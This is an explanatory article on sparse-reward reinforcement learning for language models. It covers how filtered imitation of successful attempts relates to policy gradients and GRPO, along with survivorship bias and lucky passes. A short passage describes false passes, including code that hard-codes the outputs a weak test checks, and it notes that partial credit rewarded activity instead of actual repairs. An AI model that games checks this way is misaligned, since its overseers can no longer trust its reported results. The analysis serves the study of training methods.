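# Sparse-reward reinforcement learning in language models as imitation of rare successes

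## How language models learn from pass-or-fail scores, and where luck comes in

A large language model first learns to write by predicting text that people wrote. Developers then often train it further by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *MInTRL* (2026) describes it as a central approach to training models for mathematics and code, mostly built on policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes reinforcement learning as central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. The underlying methods are older than these systems, as is a simpler family of methods that copies successful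 attempts and discards the rest.

On hard problems, most attempts fail, so the model learns nearly everything from the few that pass. Some of those attempts pass by luck, and training might preserve the effects of that luck or average them out over many attempts, depending on details of the procedure.

### One problem, eight attempts

A language model can produce a different solution each time it answers the same question, such as "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" (The answer is 24.) At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers, and a *rollout* is one complete attempt drawn from it.

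Suppose six of eight rollouts list the divisors of 360 in pairs, such as 1 × 360 and 2 × 180. Five of them miss a pair and get the wrong answer. The sixth misses one pair but counts another twice, so it still gets the correct answer, 24. The other two rollouts factorise 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5 and use the standard rule, which is to add one to each exponent and multiply the results. One gets 4 × 3 × 2 = 24, while the other multiplies the exponents without adding one and gets 6. Listing and factorising are two *strategies*, meaning recurring ways of attempting a task, each with its own success rate.

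The checker tests only the final answer. In the usual set-up, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines it, the model writes its final answer inside a marked box, a program extracts it, and the reward is 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. This is a *binary reward*. Two of the eight rollouts receive a 1. The *success rate*, p, is the probability that a rollout on this prompt passes, and two in eight is only a rough estimate of it. Rewards are *sparse* when p is close to 0. At p = 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no successes.

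The average reward in the group, 0.25, can serve as a *baseline*, a value subtracted from each reward. A pass then counts for 0.75 instead of 1, and a failure for −0.25 instead of 0.

### Copying what passed

Filtered imitation is the simpler family. Its loop has five steps:

1. Sample one or more rollouts for every prompt in a training set.
2. Check each final answer.
3. Keep the rollouts that passed and delete the others.
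4. Fine-tune the model on the kept rollouts as if a person had written them, raising the probability of every token they contain.
5. Start again with the new model.

From the eight attempts above, the training set gains one clean factorisation and one botched list. It holds no trace of the six failures.

These methods descend from expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced for the board game Hex. The expert was a tree search, a slow program that looks ahead through possible moves. A fast neural network learned to imitate the expert, and the improved network then guided the next round of search. The language-model versions mostly drop the search and use the model's own successful outputs as the expert.

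In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning once per problem, using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. They trained the model on the reasoning that reached correct answers, then repeated the process. This loop eventually stalls because the model has nothing to train on from problems it fails. For those problems, they put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and added the result to the training set without the hint, as though the model had found the solution unaided. Each round fine-tunes the original pretrained model again to avoid overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. Zelikman and colleagues stated that they were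 assuming reasoning that ends in a correct answer is better than reasoning that does not.

Later versions draw many attempts per prompt. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe one, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school maths question and dropped those with a wrong answer or wrong arithmetic. They kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, added the human-written solutions, and fine-tuned the pretrained model in a single round. The accuracy of LLaMA-7B rose from 35.9% with the human solutions alone to 41.7%. On average, 53.3 of that model's 100 attempts were correct, but only 5.25 were distinct. Removing duplicates affects the role of luck because a solution that passed once gets the same weight in training as one that passed forty times. Accuracy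 was similar with the duplicates left in.

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) originally used graded scores. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sampled several responses per prompt, kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest, fine-tuned the current model on it and repeated the process. With a binary reward, the highest possible score is 1, a pass, so Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe RAFT in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* as keeping the responses that pass, and treat it as another name for rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

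*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) also began with graded scores, in machine translation. ReST alternates a "Grow" step, which samples a large data set from the current model, with several "Improve" steps, which fine-tune on ever smaller and better subsets as the threshold for inclusion rises. With pass-or-fail scores, raising the threshold changes nothing, because any cut between 0 and 1 selects the same rollouts. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, therefore used one filter and one fine-tuning run per round. They called this ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that similarly alternates between weighting samples and refitting a model. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, ran nearly the same loop under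 the name expert iteration. With models already trained on human solutions, accuracy was highest after two rounds and then plateaued.

| Method | Attempts per prompt | What enters the training set | Model that each round fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One, greedy | Passes, plus passes obtained with a hint | The original model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 100 | Distinct passes, plus human solutions | The original model, one round only |
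| RAFT | Several | The best-scoring response (with binary rewards, the passes) | The current model |
| ReST | Several | Everything above a rising threshold, plus the original data | The previous model |
| ReST-EM | Several | Passes | The original model |
| Expert iteration, as Havrilla and colleagues ran it | 96 | Distinct passes | The original model |

Researchers use these terms loosely. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) treat "STaR" and "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" as synonyms, and they note that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 both include a stage of this kind alongside reinforcement learning.

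### Following the slope of expected reward

Policy-gradient methods estimate how a small change in the model's parameters would change the expected reward, then move the parameters in the direction that raises it, without building a data set of good examples. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to estimate that direction from sampled attempts alone and named the resulting algorithms REINFORCE.

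For each rollout, the method computes the parameter change that would make that rollout more probable. It multiplies each change by the rollout's reward, averages the results over all rollouts, and takes a small step in that direction. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the six failures on the divisor problem add nothing to the step, which makes the two passing solutions more probable. This is why Zelikman and colleagues called STaR an approximation to a policy gradient. If a baseline is subtracted from the rewards, the step also makes the six failed solutions less probable, each with a third of the weight of a pass. The usual reason for subtracting a baseline is to make the estimate less noisy.

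PPO, the standard algorithm before GRPO, obtains its baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed that network. Their method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, samples a group of n rollouts on the same prompt and gives rollout i the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

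where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. On the divisor problem the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether or not that token did anything for the result. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to this term. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64. They also limited how far a single update can move the policy and added a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

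According to Singh and colleagues, the two families differ mainly in how old their samples are. Policy-gradient training keeps drawing new attempts from the latest model, whereas filtered imitation draws a large batch from a fixed model and trains on it for a while before sampling again.

### The missing failures

*Survivorship bias* is the error of judging a strategy by its successes without counting its failures. Krakovsky (2004), reporting on the work of the Stanford organisational researcher Jerker Denrell, describes business books that trace the success of admired companies to their focus on a single core product. Many companies with the same focus did badly, but failed companies close or change course and leave little data. Denrell also points out that firms with risky strategies tend to end up either very high or very low, while cautious firms stay near the middle. Someone who studies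 only the top firms will therefore see many risk-takers and may conclude that taking risks pays, even if the typical risk-taker failed.

A file of successful rollouts leaves out the failures. One of the two passes on the divisor problem used listing and the other used factorising, so the two strategies look equally good. Among all eight attempts, however, listing failed five times out of six and factorising once out of two. The passes would look the same if listing had failed five hundred times. A model trained only on the passes gets no information about these failure rates, so the worry is that it will learn strategies that occasionally succeed instead of ones that work reliably.

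The analogy with business books may not fully apply to training. Readers of those books choose which companies to read about, and the books leave out how many firms tried each approach. In training, the policy generates the attempts itself, so each strategy appears as often as the policy uses it. In most of these methods, the updated policy also generates the next batch. Whether this is enough to correct the bias depends partly on where the luck came from.

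### Where a lucky pass comes from

A *lucky success* is a pass owed to chance, and not to a strategy that would pass reliably. Chance can enter at three points.

Luck can come from the environment, so that the same actions succeed on one occasion and fail on another. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a small gambling task to show what imitation does in that case. One of the task's three actions always pays 1, and another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. When the data come from a policy that picks among the three at random, a third of the episodes that paid exactly 1 used this gamble. A model that imitates those episodes gambles a third of the time and loses money on average (−0.17 per episode), however much data it trains on, because its examples leave out the episodes in which the gamble lost.

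Gulcehre and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own threshold filter, which could favour high-variance behaviour in a random environment. They set the problem aside for translation because they treated language tasks as deterministic. Havrilla and colleagues also described maths problems as deterministic, and offered this as one reason why plain imitation competes so well with PPO there. The assumption holds for a written solution marked against a fixed answer key, because the same text always earns the same score. It is much less safe for agents that call tools and act on outside systems over many steps, where a web page may time out or a software test may fail for reasons unrelated to the code. According to *MInTRL*, training on verifiable rewards has already spread to such agents.

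The second source of luck is the model's own sampling. Even when a given text is certain to pass or fail, one strategy can produce many different texts, so whether it passes on a given attempt depends on which tokens the software happens to draw. Luck also decides which strategies are tried. If the policy factorises in a quarter of its attempts, about one in ten groups of eight attempts will contain no factorisation, and training on that group cannot reinforce it. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) treats lucky guesses as a practical problem when it applies ReST to groups of cooperating language models. Its procedure first groups rollouts by their sequence of actions, such as searching or answering directly, and identifies the sequences that reliably earn good rewards. It then chooses a rollout to imitate from among those that follow such a sequence. This measures success by strategy, but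 someone has to define the strategies in advance.

Finally, the checker may pass a flawed attempt. The list that missed one pair and counted another twice is a *false pass* because its number is right but its reasoning is wrong. It also involves sampling luck, since the two errors cancelled by chance and a second try by the same method would probably fail. Other false passes don't depend on chance once the model has found them. If a program hard-codes the outputs that a weak test checks, it will pass every time, and more attempts will only make its success rate look more reliable.

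## Why the policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward is imitation of successes

With a reward of 0 or 1, the first updates of filtered imitation and REINFORCE point in the same direction. Any bias caused by learning only from successes must therefore also be present in the plain policy gradient, at least for that step. After that, the updates diverge, and the two methods also differ in how they use failures.

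### The gradient of the success rate

Take a single prompt. Let y stand for one complete rollout, π(y) for the probability that the policy produces it, and R(y) for its reward, 1 or 0. The symbol ∇ in front of a quantity means its gradient, the list of numbers that gives how fast the quantity changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The derivation takes five lines:

1. p = Σ π(y) R(y). The success rate is the total probability of all the rollouts that pass.
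2. ∇p = Σ R(y) ∇π(y). The score of a given text does not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change.
3. ∇p = Σ R(y) π(y) ∇log π(y). This uses the rule that ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π. The sum is now an average over rollouts from the policy itself, so sampling can estimate it.
4. ∇p = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), summing over passing rollouts only. A reward of 0 deletes every failure, and a reward of 1 leaves every success as it was.
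5. ∇p = p × (the average of ∇log π(y) over passing rollouts). Dividing π(y) by p gives the probability of y among the successes, and the p in front compensates.

The *log-likelihood* of a rollout, log π(y), is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Fine-tuning a model on a text means following ∇log π(y) for that text. The policy gradient in line 5 is therefore p times the gradient for fine-tuning the model on its own fresh successes. This equality is exact for averages over all possible rollouts, and a finite batch gives noisy estimates of both sides.

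*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains the same identity as a theorem: ∇log p equals the average of ∇log π(y) over successes. In a batch of N rollouts with K passes, REINFORCE and imitation both sum ∇log π(y) over the passes, but REINFORCE divides the sum by N and imitation divides it by K.

The divisor problem gives a numerical check. Suppose the policy factorises in a quarter of its attempts and lists in the rest. If factorising passes half the time and listing passes one time in six, the success rate is 0.25. Suppose also that training can adjust only one parameter, θ, which sets the probability of factorising, q = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Differentiating the success rate directly with respect to θ gives (1/2 − 1/6) × q(1 − q) = 0.0625.

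The gradient can also be calculated from the successes. Half of all passes come from factorising and half from listing. The gradient of the log-likelihood is 1 − q = 0.75 for a factorisation and −q = −0.25 for a list, so its average over passes is 0.25. Multiplying this by the success rate gives 0.0625 again. The update favours factorising because it accounts for half of the passes but only a quarter of the attempts.

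### One step or many

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyzes the imitation loss, which is the average of −log π(y) over the successes of a fixed old policy. Lemma 5.1 shows that when the new policy still equals the old one, the negative gradient of this loss is the REINFORCE gradient multiplied by 1/p, where p is the old policy's success rate. At p = 0.01, the imitation step is 100 times longer for the same learning rate, and dividing its learning rate by 100 would make the two steps equal.

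The lemma also holds for a set of prompts, with p as the overall success rate, if every pass counts equally. A prompt with twice the success rate then contributes twice as many training examples. Keeping the same number of passes from each prompt would instead divide each prompt's gradient by that prompt's own success rate, which changes the objective, not just the step length.

Russo then compares two training loops that differ in how many gradient steps they take before sampling again. The loop that takes one step per batch is REINFORCE. If the loop takes many steps on the same batch, the policy moves away from the one that generated the data, so the later steps are no longer policy-gradient steps for the current policy. Those steps move the current policy towards the *success-conditioned policy*, which is the distribution of the old policy's actions among successful attempts.

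In the divisor example, half of the old policy's passes are factorisations, so the frozen batch has its optimum at q = 0.5:

| Share of attempts that factorise | True success rate | Policy gradient from fresh attempts | Gradient from the frozen passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (old policy) | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.083 | 0 |
| 90% | 47% | 0.03 | −0.40 |

In the first row, the two gradients differ by the factor 1/p = 4, as the lemma requires. In the second, training on the frozen batch would no longer change the model, but fresh attempts would still push it towards factorising, and harder than at the start. In the third, the two gradients have opposite signs, so a model that had somehow reached 90% would get worse if it continued training on the old passes.

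Developers accept this limit because, as Russo notes, generating and checking rollouts often takes far more compute than extra training steps on existing ones. Singh and colleagues give the same reason for ReST-EM, since sampling continually from a changing model takes a lot of compute when the model has tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Developers can still estimate the current policy gradient from old rollouts by weighting each one by π_new(y)/π_old(y), a correction known as *importance sampling*. For long texts, however, this ratio is a product of many token-level ratios, and a few enormous weights can dominate the estimate.

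Zelikman and colleagues described STaR as an approximate policy gradient in 2022 and named two approximations it makes. It uses greedy decoding, which makes the estimate less noisy but can bias which lines of reasoning the model explores, and it takes several gradient steps on the same batch.

Another departure, which they did not list, is that STaR and ReST-EM restart every round from the original model. From the second round on, even the first step starts from a model that did not produce the data, so Lemma 5.1 does not apply. For these methods, the target of training, which is the success-conditioned policy of the latest model, predicts the outcome better than the direction of the first step does.

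### Two guarantees for a frozen batch

Even if most steps on a frozen batch are not policy-gradient steps, they should still raise the success rate, within limits, for two reasons.

The first is the expectation-maximisation reading behind ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues adapt from work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in 1997. It treats "this attempt passed" as an observation and the text of the attempt as a hidden variable. For any distribution q over passing rollouts,

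log p_new ≥ the average, over y drawn from q, of [log π_new(y) − log q(y)].

The expectation step sets q to the old policy's success-conditioned distribution, which makes the two sides equal for that policy. Sampling attempts from the old policy and deleting the failures gives samples from this q. The maximisation step then raises the right-hand side by fine-tuning the model on the passes. Since the right-hand side started at log p_old and cannot have fallen, the new success rate is at least as high as the old one.

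The guarantee requires an exact average over successes, and fine-tuning on only a few can overfit them. Singh and colleagues stop each round when the reward on held-out problems no longer improves. When all successes from several prompts are pooled, the guarantee covers the average success rate, so the rate on an individual prompt can still fall.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that fine-tuning on successes maximises a lower bound on expected reward itself. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write out the proof. It begins by expressing the new policy's success rate as an average over the old policy's rollouts, each with weight u = π_new(y)/π_old(y) if it passed and 0 if it failed. It then applies the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive number and is an equality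 only at u = 1. The result is

p_new ≥ p_old × (1 + the average of log u over the old policy's successes).

Only log π_new(y) on the right depends on the new parameters, so raising the bound means fine-tuning on the successes. Zhu and colleagues drop the constant terms in their final statement, which leaves p_old times the average log-likelihood. That bound is true but uninformative, because a log-likelihood is never positive and a success rate is never negative. With the constants kept, the bound equals the true success rate at the old policy, so raising the bound from there also raises the success rate.

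The bound captures less of the gain as the policy moves further. In the divisor example, when the model factorises half the time, the bound guarantees a success rate of 28.6% and the true rate is 33.3%. When the model factorises 90% of the time, the bound guarantees only 15.8% and the true rate is 46.7%. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) also describes this kind of bound as loose in practice, because u can be large. Qin and Springenberg add importance weights to tighten it. Their variant reached 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and they report that it can outperform ordinary fine-tuning on curated data.

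Both bounds rise with the same average log-likelihood, so both arguments favour the same policy. They support a round of filtered imitation as a safe improvement, but they do not show that it is equivalent to running REINFORCE until the policy stops improving.

### What the failures contribute

Failures drop out of the derivation at line 4, yet GRPO and most other policy-gradient methods give them a negative weight. This does not change the expected update because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over *all* rollouts from the current policy. The average is zero because the probabilities must sum to 1, so training cannot make every rollout more likely.

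Let S be the average of ∇log π(y) over successes and F the average over failures. The average over all rollouts is zero, so pS + (1 − p)F = 0, where p is the pass rate. F therefore points in the opposite direction to S and has p/(1 − p) times its length. When passes are rare, F is tiny. Almost all rollouts are failures, so the average over failures is close to the average over all rollouts.

Now subtract a constant baseline b from every reward. The expected update has two parts:

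- Successes occur with probability p and have weight 1 − b, so they contribute (1 − b)pS.
- Failures occur with probability 1 − p and have weight −b, so they contribute −b(1 − p)F, which equals b × pS.

The total is pS, the same as without a baseline, and failures supply a share b of it. The baseline b is usually set to p, so when p = 0.01, failures supply 1% of the total and imitating successes supplies the other 99%.

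A sampled GRPO update, by contrast, gives failures as much total weight as successes, with the opposite sign, whenever a group contains both. If one of eight rollouts passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success gets a weight of +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38, for a total of about −2.65. The two totals are equal in size for any number of passes because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

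Both statements are true of the same algorithm because the weights measure how hard the update pushes on each text, while the 1% measures how much of the push remains after averaging. The seven failures are different texts, so the changes that would make them less likely mostly point in unrelated directions. If all eight gradients had equal length and independent directions, the seven failures combined would produce a change about 1.0 units long, compared with 2.65 for the single success. Over many groups, the failures' contributions cancel further, until only the small average F is left.

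Dividing by the standard deviation does not change this result. For any given number of passes in a group, the passes and failures have equal total weight, and the average failure gradient is p/(1 − p) times as long as the average success gradient. Failures therefore still contribute a share p of the expected GRPO update, ignoring GRPO's limits on large updates and any scaling by answer length. At a true success rate of 1%, the rare group with one pass in eight gives the pass a weight of +2.65 and each failure a weight of −0.38, and the failures still contribute 1% of the expected update.

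The baseline also reduces noise only slightly when passes are rare. If passing and failing rollouts have gradients of similar size, subtracting the pass rate p from the reward lowers the mean squared size of a single-rollout gradient estimate by a fraction p, which is 1% at p = 0.01 and 50% at p = 0.5.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an experiment that fits the formula. The runs were strictly on-policy, as the derivation requires, and replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant baseline of 0, which trains on successes alone, or 1, which trains on failures alone. On science questions, both versions reached about the same single-attempt accuracy as standard GRPO, with 8 samples and with 1,024. This result conflicts with an earlier report that training on failures alone works better, so the theory does not settle how useful failures are in practice. A finite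 group also contains information that the expected shares leave out. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) point out that GRPO compares successes with failures on the same prompt, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards that comparison.

Once training reuses a fixed batch, the baseline starts to affect the expected update. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the one that generated the data. A more serious problem is that the objective has no maximum, because the gain from making a failed text less likely grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. Repeated steps on the same failures can therefore drive the parameters to extreme values and ruin the model. Fresh sampling prevents this because a text that has become improbable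 rarely appears in the next batch.

Le Roux and colleagues observed the effect when they trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school maths problems. As the model moved away from the policy that generated its data, uncorrected REINFORCE lost a substantial part of its accuracy. Training on successes alone avoids this instability because the log-likelihood it maximises cannot rise above zero. Filtered imitation takes many steps per batch, and without a correction only the successes are safe to reuse, so there is a reason to discard failures even if they are informative.

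### When every attempt fails

The identity describes an average over successes, but a small group of rollouts may not contain any. All N independent rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives the 92% figure for groups of eight at p = 0.01. At the same p, groups of 64, the size in the original GRPO experiments, would still fail completely 53% of the time, and an even chance of at least one pass takes 69 rollouts.

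Neither GRPO nor filtered imitation learns anything from a group in which all eight texts fail. A constant positive baseline would make those texts less likely, but GRPO's baseline is the group's mean reward, which is 0 here.

For plain REINFORCE, the expected update is still ∇p despite these empty groups. But all of it comes from the 8% of groups with a pass, so learning on a hard prompt happens in rare, abrupt updates, each shaped by whichever text happened to pass. For some other estimators, empty groups do shrink the expected update. *SERA* (2026) analyses a method that divides by the group's mean reward in order to follow ∇log p, and that skips all-fail groups. Its expected update is ∇log p multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). With eight rollouts, this factor is 0.99 at p = 0.5 and 0.07 at p = 0.01, so the hardest prompts lose most of the extra weight that the method was meant to give them.

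Larger groups reduce the abrupt changes, but the average update stays small for a method that follows expected reward, because the expression in line 5 is multiplied by p. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version. For any bounded reward, the length of the expected gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3, however far the model is from the best possible score. The constant depends on the model and the length of the output. With a binary reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which goes to zero as p does.

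Optimisers that rescale the whole batch do not help much, since the hard prompt's gradient remains small relative to the others. Razin and colleagues had more success with a short phase of supervised fine-tuning on known good answers. The gradient in this phase need not vanish when the model's own attempts are all bad. On some of their data sets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on examples for 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on examples for all of them.

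*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes how sparse successes affected a software-engineering project. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public code repositories. The first run used GRPO with a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed and 0 otherwise. In nearly every group, all the rewards were 0. Within about 30 steps, the model's outputs had lost almost all their randomness and shrunk to around four tokens.

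All-fail groups cannot have caused that collapse by themselves, because they contribute nothing to the update. Verma attributes it to the combination of a gradient that came only from a few noisy successes and a set-up that did nothing to counteract the loss of randomness. The run used no penalty for drifting from the starting model and no bonus for varied output.

Five revisions later, training stayed stable until Verma stopped it at step 146, but the model was not learning to fix more bugs. The average reward was 0.181, slightly below the 0.196 at step 16, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. By then Verma had added partial credit to the binary reward for actions such as running commands and producing code changes. This removed the groups in which every reward was zero, but it rewarded activity instead of repairs. If the reward had stayed binary, a 5% pass rate would have left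 about 66% of groups of eight without a success, and more if the passes clustered on a few easy tasks or if a pass required the full test suite.

Verma lists other causes besides sparse reward. The model may have been too weak for bugs that span a whole repository, and 280 tasks offer little variety. The case is still a fair illustration of the limit in line 5, because partial credit gave the optimiser a gradient but did not supply the successful repairs that the model had to imitate to learn from the original reward.

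## What one round of imitating successes does to a lucky strategy

Training on a fixed batch of successes moves the model towards the success-conditioned policy, which has an exact formula. According to this formula, one round makes the model less likely to use strategies that mostly pass by luck, though often only slightly.

### Bayes' rule applied to successes

Let π₀(a) be the probability that the old policy takes action a, Q(a) the success rate of the attempts that take it, and p the overall success rate. An action can be a single token or a whole strategy. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the action among attempts that passed:

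π₊(a) = P(a | pass) = P(a) × P(pass | a) / P(pass) = π₀(a) × Q(a) / p

Imitation therefore multiplies each action's old probability by its success rate and divides by the average success rate. Russo proves this for every point in a rollout, where Q and p are the old policy's chances of passing from that point on.

Suppose an AI agent handles customer service for a shop. A customer with five open orders writes "please cancel my order", and each of the five is equally likely to be the one the customer means. The agent can gamble by cancelling one at once, which is right 20% of the time. It can also ask which order the customer means, which works 80% of the time because some customers answer unclearly. The old policy gambles in 99% of conversations. On average, 1,000 conversations then look like this:

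| Strategy | Attempts | Passes | Share of attempts | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one at once | 990 | 198 | 99% | 96.1% |
| Ask first | 10 | 8 | 1% | 3.9% |

After a round of imitation, the model gambles in 96.1% of conversations and asks in 3.9%, nearly four times as often as before. Its success rate rises from 20.6% to 22.3%. (The calculation assumes that training changes how often the model uses each strategy, but not how well each one works.)

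Training on the 206 passes reduces gambling, because a strategy that often fails contributes fewer passes per attempt. Someone who saw only those passes might still conclude that gambling is the way to succeed, which is the mistake in the business books. Dividing a strategy's share of the passes by its share of the attempts gives its success rate relative to the average, which is 0.97 for gambling and 3.88 for asking. Imitation copies the shares of the passes without that division, so a strategy's earlier popularity counts for as much as its success rate.

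One round of imitating successes multiplies the odds of one strategy over another by the ratio of their success rates. Here, that lowers the odds of gambling over asking from 99 to 1 to about 25 to 1. To overtake gambling in a single round, asking would have to succeed more than 99 times as often, but gambling passes 20% of the time, so the ratio can't exceed five.

### How much the success rate rises

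The bounds for a frozen batch already imply that exact imitation of successes cannot lower the success rate. Bayes' rule also gives the size of the gain. For a single decision, the new success rate is the average of Q(a) under the new policy:

Σ π₊(a) Q(a) = Σ π₀(a) Q(a)² / p = p + Var(Q) / p

The last step holds because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Var(Q) is the variance of the success rates across the actions the old policy takes. The gain is zero only if all those actions succeed equally often.

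Dividing the gain by p gives the relative improvement, Var(Q)/p², which Russo calls *action-influence*. It measures how much the old policy's random choice of action affects the chance of success. In the customer-service example, the variance is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.6², or about 0.0036, and p² is about 0.042, so the action-influence is 0.084. This matches the 8.4% rise from 20.6% to 22.3%. For rollouts with many decisions, Russo proves that the relative gain from any point onwards is at least the action-influence at that point. It can be larger because the later decisions improve too.

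Action-influence also equals the distance that the policy moves, if the measure of distance is the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = Σ (π₊(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a)

Trust-region methods, such as PPO, look for the largest improvement among policies close to the old one. Russo connects filtered imitation to these methods by proving that the success-conditioned policy exactly solves a problem of this kind. Among all policies within a certain chi-squared budget, it has the largest improvement, to a first approximation that ignores how the new policy changes which situations come up. Developers normally choose such a budget themselves, but here the data determine it, because it equals the total action-influence over the situations that successful rollouts pass through.

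The divergence divides by π₀(a), so it grows quickly when a rare action becomes common, but only a little when a common action is dropped. If the divergence is limited to 1, an action that the old policy took once in 10,000 attempts can rise to a probability of about 1%. The same limit on forward KL divergence, a more usual measure, would let it rise to about 16%. This divergence therefore restricts a reliable but seldom-used strategy more than forward KL would.

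If two actions succeed almost equally often, one round of imitation barely changes the policy. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the old policy picks each half the time. The better option accounts for 50.5% of the successes, so imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better option would give 50.5%, so the round closes 1% of the gap. For the customer-service agent, the round closes only about 3% of the gap between 20.6% and 80%.

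Because a model's improvement is linked to how much it changes, a developer could estimate the gain by comparing the old and new models' next-token probabilities along successful rollouts, without generating or checking new attempts. If the probabilities are nearly the same, the model has hardly improved. Russo leaves open how well this works in realistic training, where the fit is only approximate.

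### The case that imitation counts on luck

A method can be guaranteed not to make a policy worse and still leave it far from the best one, and earlier critics measured that distance. Most of them studied *return-conditioned* models, such as Decision Transformer. These models are trained on recorded attempts to predict each action from the total reward, or return, that the attempt earned. Given a high target return, such a model acts as the high-scoring attempts did. When the reward is binary and the target is 1, this is success conditioning.

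Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) construct a more extreme version of the customer-service problem in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* A good action passes 99% of the time and a bad one passes 1% of the time, but the old policy chooses the bad one in 99% of attempts, so the two actions produce equally many passes. A model that imitates the passes therefore chooses each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts, however much data it has, although always choosing the good action would succeed in 99%. By Russo's measure, this round is still a large success because it raises the success rate from 2% to 50%.

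Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a general limit on the shortfall. With a suitable target, the policy's average return falls short of the best possible by at most

ε × (1/α + 3) × H²

where ε is the largest chance that the environment departs from its predictable behaviour at a step, α is the share of the data that reaches the target, and H is the number of steps. If ε is zero and the data include attempts that reach the best possible return, conditioning on that return gives an optimal policy.

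Sparse rewards are risky because of the ratio of ε to α. For a one-step task with ε = 0.01, the limit is 5 percentage points if half the attempts pass. If only 1% pass, every pass could be a fluke, and the limit is uninformative because it exceeds 100 points.

In the gambling task of Paster and colleagues, the model that imitates episodes with a return of 1 gets an average return of -0.17. The random policy that generated its data does worse, averaging below -0.5, because the task's third action is also a losing gamble. Even in this example, imitation improved on the old policy, though it fell short of the best one.

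Paster and colleagues found the same weakness in games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half of the recorded games come from a near-optimal player and half from one that plays only in that column. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. A return-conditioned transformer averaged 0.8 and a simpler network 0.24. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the return-conditioned transformer won about 57% of games. Its results did not improve as the data set grew from 5% of the 5 million steps to all of them.

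Paster and colleagues prove that imitation can reliably reach an outcome only if knowing that an attempt reached it gives no extra information about the environment's random events. A win in Connect Four fails this condition, because knowing that the player won raises the probability that the opponent forgot to block.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts attempts into groups that are independent of the environment's luck. It then labels each attempt with its group's average return and conditions on that label. ESPER averaged 0.99 at Connect Four with either network and won about 81% of games of 2048. The group averages include lost games, so a data set of wins alone would not be enough.

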